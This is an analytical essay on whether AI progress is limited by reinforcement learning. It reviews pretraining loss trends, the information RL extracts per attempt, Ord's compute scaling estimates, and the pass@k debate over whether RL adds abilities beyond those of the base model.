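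Ivanov's regression used three mixtures of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made up of three datasets. All the text dated from after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised it. The models' losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the 52% result hardly changed with the choice of mixture. Losses on individual datasets agreed less consistently.

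This makes Ord's explanation less likely without ruling it out. None of the 19 models came from OpenAI. They also differed so much in size that large models would tend to beat small ones on every kind of text, which would produce a strong correlation even if some developers had favoured code. The objection concerns a change within one company, and OpenAI could test it directly by publishing losses for the same base models on ordinary prose.

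Even if the improvement is real, it may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, criticises the METR analysis for omitting what gw considers the default explanation. In this explanation, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed its problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas at once, and quickly scaled up with computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR placed the break close to that date. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but treats it as the one that alternatives must improve on.

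Anthropic's curve partly tests gw's account, because Anthropic had no comparable failure. The listed values suggest a milder change than 机器之心 describes when it calls the curve much steeper in 2026. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 by November, with the best internal model, or about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier pace. If a discovery had made pretraining seven times faster for everyone, Anthropic's loss should have fallen faster than this. Anthropic's smaller speedup fits gw's view that much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up, but it would also fit a discovery that OpenAI kept to itself.

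### Whether better pretraining relieves the bottleneck

Loss has fallen faster, but ability has not accelerated as much. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable speed-up in Epoch AI's index, which suggests that the relation between loss and index scores is unstable. In Kaplan's charts, GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At that rate, the much larger fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should alone have added about 50 points. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, only 27 points more than o3, and that gain includes the effect of any further improvement in RL.

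The shortfall has at least two possible explanations. RL, or the tests themselves, may have become the constraint, so that better base models no longer yield their full benefit. Or the same fall in loss may bring larger or smaller gains depending on the starting level of loss, which would make an estimate based on GPT-4.5 of little use. A single pair of models is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations.

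Anthropic's unreleased models provide a few more pairs. Kaplan's charts show three, all from 2026, and the table sets each beside a released model with a somewhat higher loss:

| Released model (loss, score) | Internal model (loss, score) | Fall in loss | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 (0.248, 174.6) | August (0.238, 175.8) | 0.010 | 1.2 |
| Opus 5.5 (0.243, 177.4) | September (0.231, 181.8) | 0.012 | 4.4 |
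| Fable 5.2 (0.237, 179.4) | November (0.225, 186.3) | 0.012 | 6.9 |

The two models in a pair may also differ in their post-training, so the base models may not explain the whole gap in score. In each pair, the internal model had the better base model and the higher score. Its advantage in loss was almost the same each time, but its advantage in score ranged from 1.2 to 6.9 points. Post-training also seems to have kept improving, since the internal model from August and Fable 5.2 had nearly the same loss, but the later model scored 3.6 points higher.

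So both stages contributed in 2026, and we can't divide the credit precisely. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI likewise attributes the model to large bets on pretraining and RL together. Premise 1 describes OpenAI's progress in 2025 well, but describes its progress in 2026 less well.

This matters because the bottleneck argument depends on the unstated premise that no other existing method can make up for slower progress from RL. Pretraining, the oldest of those methods, improved substantially just when critics were calling for new ones. It did not require ever larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, in many cases far fewer. Kaplan attributes the gains mainly to better algorithms, and thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding that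 amount in any single run. Raschka had asked for a plot of OpenAI's losses against training compute, which would show whether the same is true there.

Some researchers doubt that further progress from RL depends on better base models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that surpasses human AI researchers. Kaplan expects that companies facing a limit on pretraining would put far more RL into smaller base models, which would make sense only if RL could still improve them. Ivanov's more cautious estimate implies that freezing the quality of base models would roughly halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov regards it as far from certain that the estimate applies to the leading companies.

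Better pretraining therefore reduces the dependence on RL but does not end it, because a company must still pay for the attempts that RL learns from. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up, the extra help from pretraining will shrink once the backlog of ideas runs out, and the price of further RL will matter more again.

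## What reinforcement learning costs per unit of progress

Critics who call RL too expensive usually make one of two complaints, and they often fail to distinguish them. One is that RL gives a model very little to learn from per unit of compute. The other is that its returns diminish, so that each gain takes many times more compute than the last. A method can have either problem without the other; for example, it might learn slowly but steadily. Ord argued in essays from the autumn of 2025 that RL has both.

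### Bits per attempt

Under the formula Patel used, a pass-or-fail result carries at most 1 bit of information at a 50% success rate and about 0.08 bits at 1%. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) divides this information by the number of tokens the model generates before it receives the result, and takes 10,000 as typical. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from China, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and a later version used about 23,000.

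In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. At a log-perplexity of 0.9, roughly GPT-4o's on OpenAI's code, the average surprise is 0.9 / ln 2, or 1.3 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens provide up to 13,000 bits. An RL attempt of the same length provides 1 bit at a 50% success rate, which is 13,000 times less than pretraining. At a 1% success rate, it provides 160,000 times less than pretraining.

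Ord reached a similar ratio by another route. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and Ord estimates that about 3 remain for most of pretraining. He checks this against GPT-4, which had roughly 10¹² parameters, enough to store 3 × 10¹³ bits, and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which also comes to 3 bits per token. RL compares even less favorably on longer tasks. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites, and Ord guesses that a million of those might be output. An RL attempt with a million output tokens would yield at most one bit in total.

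These figures are upper limits, and the pretraining figure is probably the looser of the two, because part of a model's error in predicting ordinary text comes from noise that no amount of training can make predictable, such as the digits that follow "her phone number is".

Patel's extension concerns how the yield changes as a model improves. The table assumes attempts of 10,000 tokens.

| Success rate | Most bits per attempt | Tokens written per bit |
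|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 880,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | 124,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.081 | 124,000 |

Patel argues that most of a model's improvement, measured in compute, happens at success rates where RL yields almost nothing. These rates take up little space on a linear axis from 0% to 100%, but under the usual scaling laws, going from one success in 100,000 to one in 10,000 takes about as much compute as going from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The rare successes also arrive irregularly, which makes the updates erratic. In his account, RL works well only after pretraining has brought the success rate well above 1%.

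The last row matters because many practical uses need a model that succeeds more than 99% of the time, and as Ord points out, an almost certain success is as uninformative as an almost certain failure. Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing problems well. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) permanently removed any problem that the model had solved in at least 90% of its attempts, and the final results improved. Graders that give partial credit could also raise the limit, though Ord doubts that a model could get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

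### What a bit is worth

Small amounts of information from RL can have large effects. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, which consistently improved its mathematics. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, for a total of 1.64 million attempts. The grader supplied at most one bit per attempt, or about 200 kilobytes overall. At 1.3 bits per token, pretraining would supply as much information in 1.3 million tokens, about the length of ten novels. Ten more novels would probably not make a noticeable difference to a model already trained on much of the internet.

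The likely explanation is that RL's bits are more valuable, as Patel conceded. Ord raises the same objection himself, noting that much of the internet consists of things like the exact wording of a hasty comment. Beren Millidge builds a theory on this idea in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, though he calls it speculative. He argues that pretraining rewards a model for predicting everything, so much of each update doesn't help with a given task, whereas an RL update concerns only that task. He notes that RL often brings strong gains within ten steps, which pretraining almost never does.

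Millidge also compares RL with training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token, so that only the training objective differs. Imitation gives a loss at every token, yet in practice works less well than RL. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the model wrote those tokens itself. The only outside information is which attempts passed, and RL uses that too. The comparison does show that the number of tokens with a loss is a poor measure of how much a model can learn.

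On this theory, RL can make a short, precise change to an already strong model, but it could not teach a language from scratch. That would explain why companies have put so much work into mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on text that resembles the behaviour they want. Mid-training raises the success rate before RL begins, so part of the cost of a skill gained through RL is counted in the pretraining budget.

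Ord suspects that this shortage of information would make models very good at what they practise but little better at anything else, so a company would have to pay for each skill separately. The evidence is mixed. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics and found steady gains on other mathematics tests, almost none in programming or science, and a decline among larger models on logic puzzles. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many other tasks, one improved while the other got worse.

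### Why a constant handicap does not flatten the curve

Even if RL's bits were worth no more than pretraining's, it would not follow that its returns flatten. Suppose that a model's score rises in a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic axis:

score = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*

Now suppose that RL extracts one ten-thousandth as much from each unit of compute, so that *C* becomes *C* / 10,000. The score is then

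*a* + *b* log₁₀(*C* / 10,000) = (*a* − 4*b*) + *b* log₁₀ *C*

The handicap shifts the line but leaves its slope at *b*. A developer has to spend 10,000 times as much to reach any given score, but each further tenfold increase in spending raises the score by the same amount as it would without the handicap. The line would flatten only if the handicap grew during training.

The compute needed per training step can grow if answers get longer. During DeepSeek's training of R1, answer length grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length is proportional to the number of steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

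Developers can partly control how long a model thinks. Meta penalized thinking time during RL for its model Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model first improved on tests such as AIME by thinking for longer, then learned to solve the same problems in far fewer tokens. After that, its answers grew longer again as its scores rose further.

### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

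The argument that returns are flattening therefore needs evidence about slopes. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's AIME score, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Ord compared the two graphs in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but he judged that each covered a factor of about 100, and a version with relative values later confirmed this.

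Over that hundredfold range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord describes the RL slope as almost exactly half the inference slope. The same gain would then take twice as many tenfold increases, so he concludes that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference compute. Rounding the slope to half affects this estimate somewhat. A rise of 33 points over two tenfold increases is 16.5 points for each, and at that rate a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times more RL compute.

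Ord then looked at a graph from the launch of o3 that plotted the training of o1 and o3 on one line. The score rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, which roughly fits his rule. He also compared how many tokens the models needed to reach the same score. With about ten times the RL compute of o1, o3 needed about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3, which Ord says fits another tenfold increase in RL compute. That last comparison is weak support, because OpenAI hadn't said how much RL GPT-5 received.

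To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves performance about as much as 100 times more training compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching one of those steps would take six tenfold increases, or a million times more RL compute.

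Scaling up RL had still added little to the total cost of training, because companies started out spending almost nothing on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, making it ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the cost of pretraining, or by about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that RL cost as much as pretraining for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading companies were close behind. Increasing RL a millionfold from that level would mean replacing every processor in xAI's data centre with five new data centres.

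Ord softened his forecast slightly between versions of *How Well Does RL Scale?* In October 2025, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in compute, and wrote that the field may have lost its ability to turn compute into intelligence. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a 10-fold or 100-fold increase, and wrote that the field may be losing that ability. In both versions, he saw letting models think for longer as the main route left.

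### The cost of longer answers

Whether a gain comes from training or inference matters because a company pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord tried to separate the two kinds of gain in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. He assumed that it had the same base model as Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The losses Kaplan published in 2026 support this assumption, since they are the same for both models.

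Ord plotted 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it used and drew a trend line through them. He calls the gap between 3.6's score and that line, at the same number of tokens, the RL boost. He attributes the rest of the improvement to 3.7's longer answers, which were up to 30 times the length of 3.6's on the first of these tests.

| Test | RL boost (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
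|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The shares depend on how one assigns credit. Ord says RL taught the model to use long answers, so one could equally credit RL with the whole gain. But his division is the right one for costs, because RL added perhaps 1% to the cost of training these early models, while answers 30 times as long cost about 30 times as much on every use.

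Ord's exchange rate also gives a reason to keep expanding RL. Suppose a company has spent *T* on pretraining and *T* on RL, and expects to spend *D* on running the model. Using three times as many tokens per answer would add 2*D* to its costs. Increasing RL tenfold should bring the same improvement and would add 9*T*, so it is cheaper whenever *D* is more than 4.5 times *T*. Ord writes that the leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them, but doesn't say how much more. For a very popular model, expanding RL could remain worthwhile well past the point at which he thought it would stop being cheap.

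Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from RL comes through longer answers, but disputes how long the added cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a pace of about fivefold a year. Across tasks, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, through smaller models, more concise reasoning and better hardware.

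At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost disappears in about one and a half to two years. This helps people who can wait, but anyone who needs the strongest model available still pays the higher price, and pays it again for the next model if its advantage also comes from longer answers. Epoch AI adds that the fall in cost may look faster than it is, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

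Epoch AI also objects to the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read slopes from a few points on OpenAI's graphs, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders can't see. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the budget. A better algorithm can change the slope considerably. As evidence, Epoch AI cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues in which one recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO.

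### What controlled experiments show

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how results depend on RL compute. Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on 1,000 problems held back from the same collection. The average pass rate *R* followed a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

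*R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, *C* is the compute used, and *A* is the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. At *C*mid the model has made half of the total gain, and *B* determines how steeply the curve rises. If *R*₀ = 0.25, *A* = 0.61 and *B* = 1, the pass rate is 0.43 at *C*mid, 0.58 at ten times that compute and 0.61 at a hundred times. The first tenfold increase in compute therefore adds 15 percentage points, and the second adds 3.

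The ceiling *A* applies only to one model, one set of training problems and one recipe, so it is not the general limit that critics seem to have in mind. Khatri and colleagues raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61 just by doing the calculations in the model's final layer with more precise numbers. Better objectives, larger batches, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Other popular changes, such as different ways of normalising the advantages, mostly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

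They combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL. Removing any one of these choices hardly changed *A*, so a change that matters a lot in a weak recipe may matter little in a strong one. Some recipes that did better at low compute fell behind at higher compute. In the largest experiment, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 100,000 GPU-hours, on older processors, for the RL that produced R1-Zero, an early version of R1. This was 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain the model.

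Tan and colleagues described their results with a different formula, one without a ceiling. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found that the failure rate *L*, which is 1 minus the pass rate, fell as a power of compute:

log *L* = −*k*(*N*) log *C* + *E*(*N*), with *k*(*N*) = *K*max / (1 + *N*₀ / *N*)

*N* is the number of parameters, *E*(*N*) sets the starting level and *k* measures how well a model turns compute into fewer failures. It increases with size but levels off towards *K*max. One of their fits, with *K*max = 0.152 and *N*₀ = 17.4 billion, implies the following:

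| Model size | Fall in failure rate per tenfold increase in RL compute | Extra compute to halve failures |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 10% | 8 million times |
| 32 billion | 20% | 1,100 times |
| 72 billion | 25% | 290 times |
| Limit for very large models | 30% | 96 times |

The larger multiples are far beyond what Tan and colleagues tested. Even so, RL that takes far too much compute to be practical for a small model can be practical for a large one. OpenAI's charts give similar or better figures. In the o1 graph, failures fell from 67% to 34% with 100 times more compute, close to the limit in the table. In the o3 graph, they fell from 74% to 12% with 10,000 times more compute, halving with about every 33-fold increase. The tests were different, so the comparison is loose.

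Tan and colleagues used only standard GRPO on mathematics, with answers of at most 4,096 tokens, so *K*max, like *A*, is not a universal constant. They also found that a developer short of problems can reuse them. For a fixed amount of training, going through a smaller set up to 25 times did no clear harm, though 100 times led to overfitting.

A curve with a ceiling and one without can look the same for most of a training run. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line against log compute to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the sigmoid. The straight lines in Ord's charts are therefore weak evidence about whether a ceiling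 lies ahead, and Ord himself suggests that they are the middle of a larger S-curve.

Some of the flattening also comes from how performance is measured. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it must level off eventually, even if the model's skill keeps growing. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) avoided this limit in two video games by giving agents Elo ratings, as in chess, based on which agent scored higher in the same situations. Every tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points in one game and 224 in the other, and the trend predicted results at up to 100 times the compute of the original experiments. These were small networks without language pretraining, and the Google DeepMind team doubts that such laws exist for every environment.

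The most relevant newer finding for language models is that the slope, meaning the improvement from each tenfold increase in RL compute, depends on pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models pretrained on more games had a steeper slope. Their fitted law also implied that the best share of the total budget to spend on RL rises as the budget grows, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. Checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same link between pretraining and the slope.

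This makes it risky to extend Ord's line into the future. The base models of o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, so his charts show RL applied to base models of nearly constant quality. If the chess result also holds for language models, the better base models of 2026 should have made RL more productive.

### Progress since Ord's forecast

Leading companies have published little about RL compute since then. Meta reported in April 2026 that Muse Spark's success on its training tasks rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and that its accuracy on unseen tasks rose smoothly too. There was no sign of a plateau. But a step can take more compute as answers lengthen, so Meta's graphs don't show how much compute each gain required.

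Comparing models directly gives a rougher test. o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-5, OpenAI's strongest model when Ord wrote, is set at 150 on Epoch AI's closely related scale, and a year later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176 on Anthropic's. At 6.5 points per tenfold increase, that 26-point gain would have taken about 10,000 times as much RL compute. If RL and pretraining had started out costing the same and only RL had grown, total training costs would have risen about 5,000-fold.

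Nothing like that happened, at least at Anthropic, whose models made similar progress. Ord estimated that pretraining a model when he wrote took about 10²⁵ operations, and McCandlish says most of the 2026 Claude models took less than ten times that to train. Companies must have found ways to make progress with less compute, including better pretraining and probably better post-training.

Ord may therefore have been right that simply scaling up the RL of 2025 would soon cost too much. But his larger conclusion, that longer thinking was the main way left to make progress, assumed that pretraining had stalled and that RL would stay as inefficient as it was in OpenAI's early charts. Pretraining started improving again, and the controlled experiments give good reason to doubt that RL will stay that inefficient.

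RL is inefficient, both in the information it gets from each token and in the compute that each further gain requires. The evidence that its gains have a ceiling is much weaker. Researchers have fitted ceilings only to particular combinations of model, problems and training recipe, and have raised them by changing the combination. Whether more RL costs too much, as Premise 2 claims, therefore depends partly on how heavily customers use the model. By Ord's own exchange rate between RL and inference compute, a company with few users would soon do better to let its model think for longer than to train it further, while one with heavy traffic could justify far more RL.

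## Whether reinforcement learning teaches anything the base model could not do

Even if a company can afford much more RL, its models might gain few new abilities from it. According to Premise 3, RL only makes a model more likely to produce solutions its base model could already produce. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems. If the base model eventually solves everything the trained model solves, RL has made the model more reliable but hasn't enabled it to solve new problems.

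### Pass@*k*

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A benchmark's pass@*k* is the average of this over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

A model that is better with one attempt may be worse with many. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. Suppose that after RL the model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. It scores 70% at every *k*, and the base model overtakes it at 120 attempts.

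Testers don't know *p*, so they collect *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the number *c* that are correct. Putting *c*/*n* into the formula gives too low a result on average. The unbiased estimate is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no success. With two successes in ten attempts and *k* = 5, there are 252 possible sets, of which 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. Using *p* = 0.2 in the simpler formula would give 67%.

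### The crossover in open models

Most of the debate goes back to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), which reported crossovers like this in real models. The paper compared each of several open models that other groups had trained with RLVR to the model it had started from. For mathematics, these were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, tested on six sets of problems ranging from school arithmetic to AIME. The paper also compared models on programming and on mathematics problems with images. The models made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

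The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than the trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that the trained version solved. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, four were solved only by the base model and one only by the trained model.

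Yue and colleagues also trained the smallest Qwen2.5 model themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it throughout training. The table gives scores in percent.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
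| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the narrowing on new problems came late, after most of the gain in accuracy. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps is about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems. The narrowing also depended on the algorithm and the test. The researchers compared the 150-step GRPO model with models trained by five other algorithms. Three of the five (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) scored 0.1 to 0.6 points above the base model at 256 attempts on the new problems. All six scored slightly above it on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

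Distillation, by contrast, produced a Qwen model that beat its base model at every *k* after learning to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. Yue and colleagues attributed this to reasoning patterns it learned from the stronger model. They concluded that the reasoning of RLVR models "remain[s] bounded" by that of their base models, but they limited this conclusion to current methods and thought that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change it.

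In the paper's own results, the trained models' pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so even if the base model sets a ceiling, RL had left these models far below it.

### How training can lose solutions

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail, so it cannot reinforce a solution the model never produces. This explains why models newly solve few of the hardest problems after RL, but not why they would stop solving problems they used to solve occasionally.

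Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers an explanation based on strategies that a model uses for many different problems. In Liu's idealised version of RLVR, training changes how often the model picks each strategy:

new share ∝ old share × e^(τ × average success rate)

Suppose strategy A solves 70% of the problems, strategy B solves the other 30%, and neither works on the other's problems. A base model that picks each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@16 of almost 100%. Because A succeeds more often on average, training makes the model pick it more often. Once the model picks A 99% of the time, pass@1 has risen to about 70%, but pass@16 has fallen to 74% because the model now solves B's problems in only 1% of attempts.

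Liu proves that if every strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 makes the model less likely to solve at least one problem. The base model overtakes the trained model at large *k* only if this loss also falls on the hardest problems. There is no loss if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because the model can switch to it without doing worse on any of them. There would also be no loss if the model had a separate policy for each problem, because training on one could not affect the others.

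The paper concludes that "reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but its proof assumes a fixed list of strategies, each with a fixed success rate on each problem. The theorem doesn't apply if RL makes a strategy more reliable or combines two strategies into a new one. The two sides disagree about whether RL can do either.

### Correct answers from bad reasoning

Guessing is also more likely to succeed when *k* is large. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. A model that can rule out some answers would do better. Part of the base models' success at large *k* may therefore be luck.

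Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They pointed out that a program can hardly pass a full set of unit tests by luck, and that the same crossover appeared in programming. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. The base model had solved seven of these, and they found sound reasoning for five of the six they could judge. For the trained model, they found sound reasoning for four out of six. This shows that base models can find real solutions to hard problems, but the sample is too small to determine how much of the crossover comes from guessing.

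Wen, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia introduced a stricter measure, CoT-pass@*k*, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). It counts an attempt as a success only if both the chain of thought and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RLVR, at up to 1,024 attempts. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain of thought several times.

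On ordinary pass@*k*, the base model caught up as before, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead at every *k* on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The gap was clearer on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks the difference was small because the base model already solved most problems correctly within a few attempts. Performance on Minerva did not improve, perhaps because it includes physics and free-form answers, whereas the RL training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

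Wen and colleagues also explain how a grader that checks only answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of attempts use sound reasoning. Suppose also that sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 10% of the time. Then 26% of answers are correct, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.44. Under GRPO, sound attempts get an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about +1.5, and unsound ones get about −0.4. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common as long as sound reasoning produces right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. If a bad shortcut worked more often, training would reinforce it instead.

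This derivation shows only that sound reasoning becomes more frequent, which Yue and colleagues would accept. The experiment is stronger evidence against their view, because the base model still trailed the trained model after 1,024 attempts. Its weak point is the judge, since a judge that occasionally approves bad reasoning has many chances to do so in 1,024 attempts, and one that learned from an RL-trained model may be biased towards the style of such models. Wen and colleagues reduced the problem of occasional errors by also reporting results that counted an attempt as correct only if every verdict on it was favourable, and the trained model still scored highly.

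### Training on harder problems

Another reply is that standard RLVR does lose solutions, but because of the choice of training problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, this suggests that *p* is about 1/8, and at that rate the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. More training on such a problem cannot noticeably improve its pass@256, but it still makes the model's attempts more alike. On two harder benchmarks, extending training from five passes through the problems to twenty raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

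They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Standard GRPO gives no training signal on these problems, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and every attempt has the same reward. So they gave each wrong attempt a reward of −1 and did not subtract the mean. This pushed the model away from the wrong answers it had tried, and pass@256 on the harder benchmarks rose above the base model's. The lack of a signal from all-wrong groups therefore comes from GRPO's formula, and other forms of RL need not have this limit.

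A refined version of this method also kept some training on problems with a few successes. On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 53.3% for the base model, 46.7% for GRPO and 63.3% for the refined version. The benchmark has 30 problems, so GRPO solved two fewer than the base model and the refined version solved three more. On the other three benchmarks, the refined version matched the base model at 256 attempts or beat it by less than half a percentage point. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on AIME and MATH-500, so a user who wants a single answer might prefer GRPO.

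Chen and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, although it lost more problems than it gained. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in another 256, so it can seem to have learned something even if nothing has changed.

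Longer training can produce much larger effects. *ProRL* (2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, ran RL for far more steps than usual. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares ProRL's model with the base model on puzzles about colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. On three versions, the base model solved 10% to 14% at the first attempt and ProRL's model solved 96% to 100%. Given enough attempts, the base model also reached 100%, after 64 on one version, 512 on another and 2,048 on the hardest. On a fourth version, ProRL's model scored 88% with one attempt and 98% with two, while the base model scored 0% in both cases. The first three results fit Yue's account, despite the large gain in reliability. The fourth looks more like a new ability, though the base model might still succeed if given thousands of attempts.

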